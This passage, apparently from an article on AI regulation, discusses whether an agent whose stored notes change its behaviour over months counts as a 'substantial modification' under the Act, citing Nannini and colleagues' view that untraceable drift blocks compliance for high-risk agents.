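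Carried state raises a harder legal question, because an agent that keeps notes, as Holloran's does, can behave differently after five months even if nobody has changed the model or the software. The Act distinguishes adaptation the provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which can bring new duties. Nannini and colleagues find this boundary unclear for agents that change as they run, and conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.
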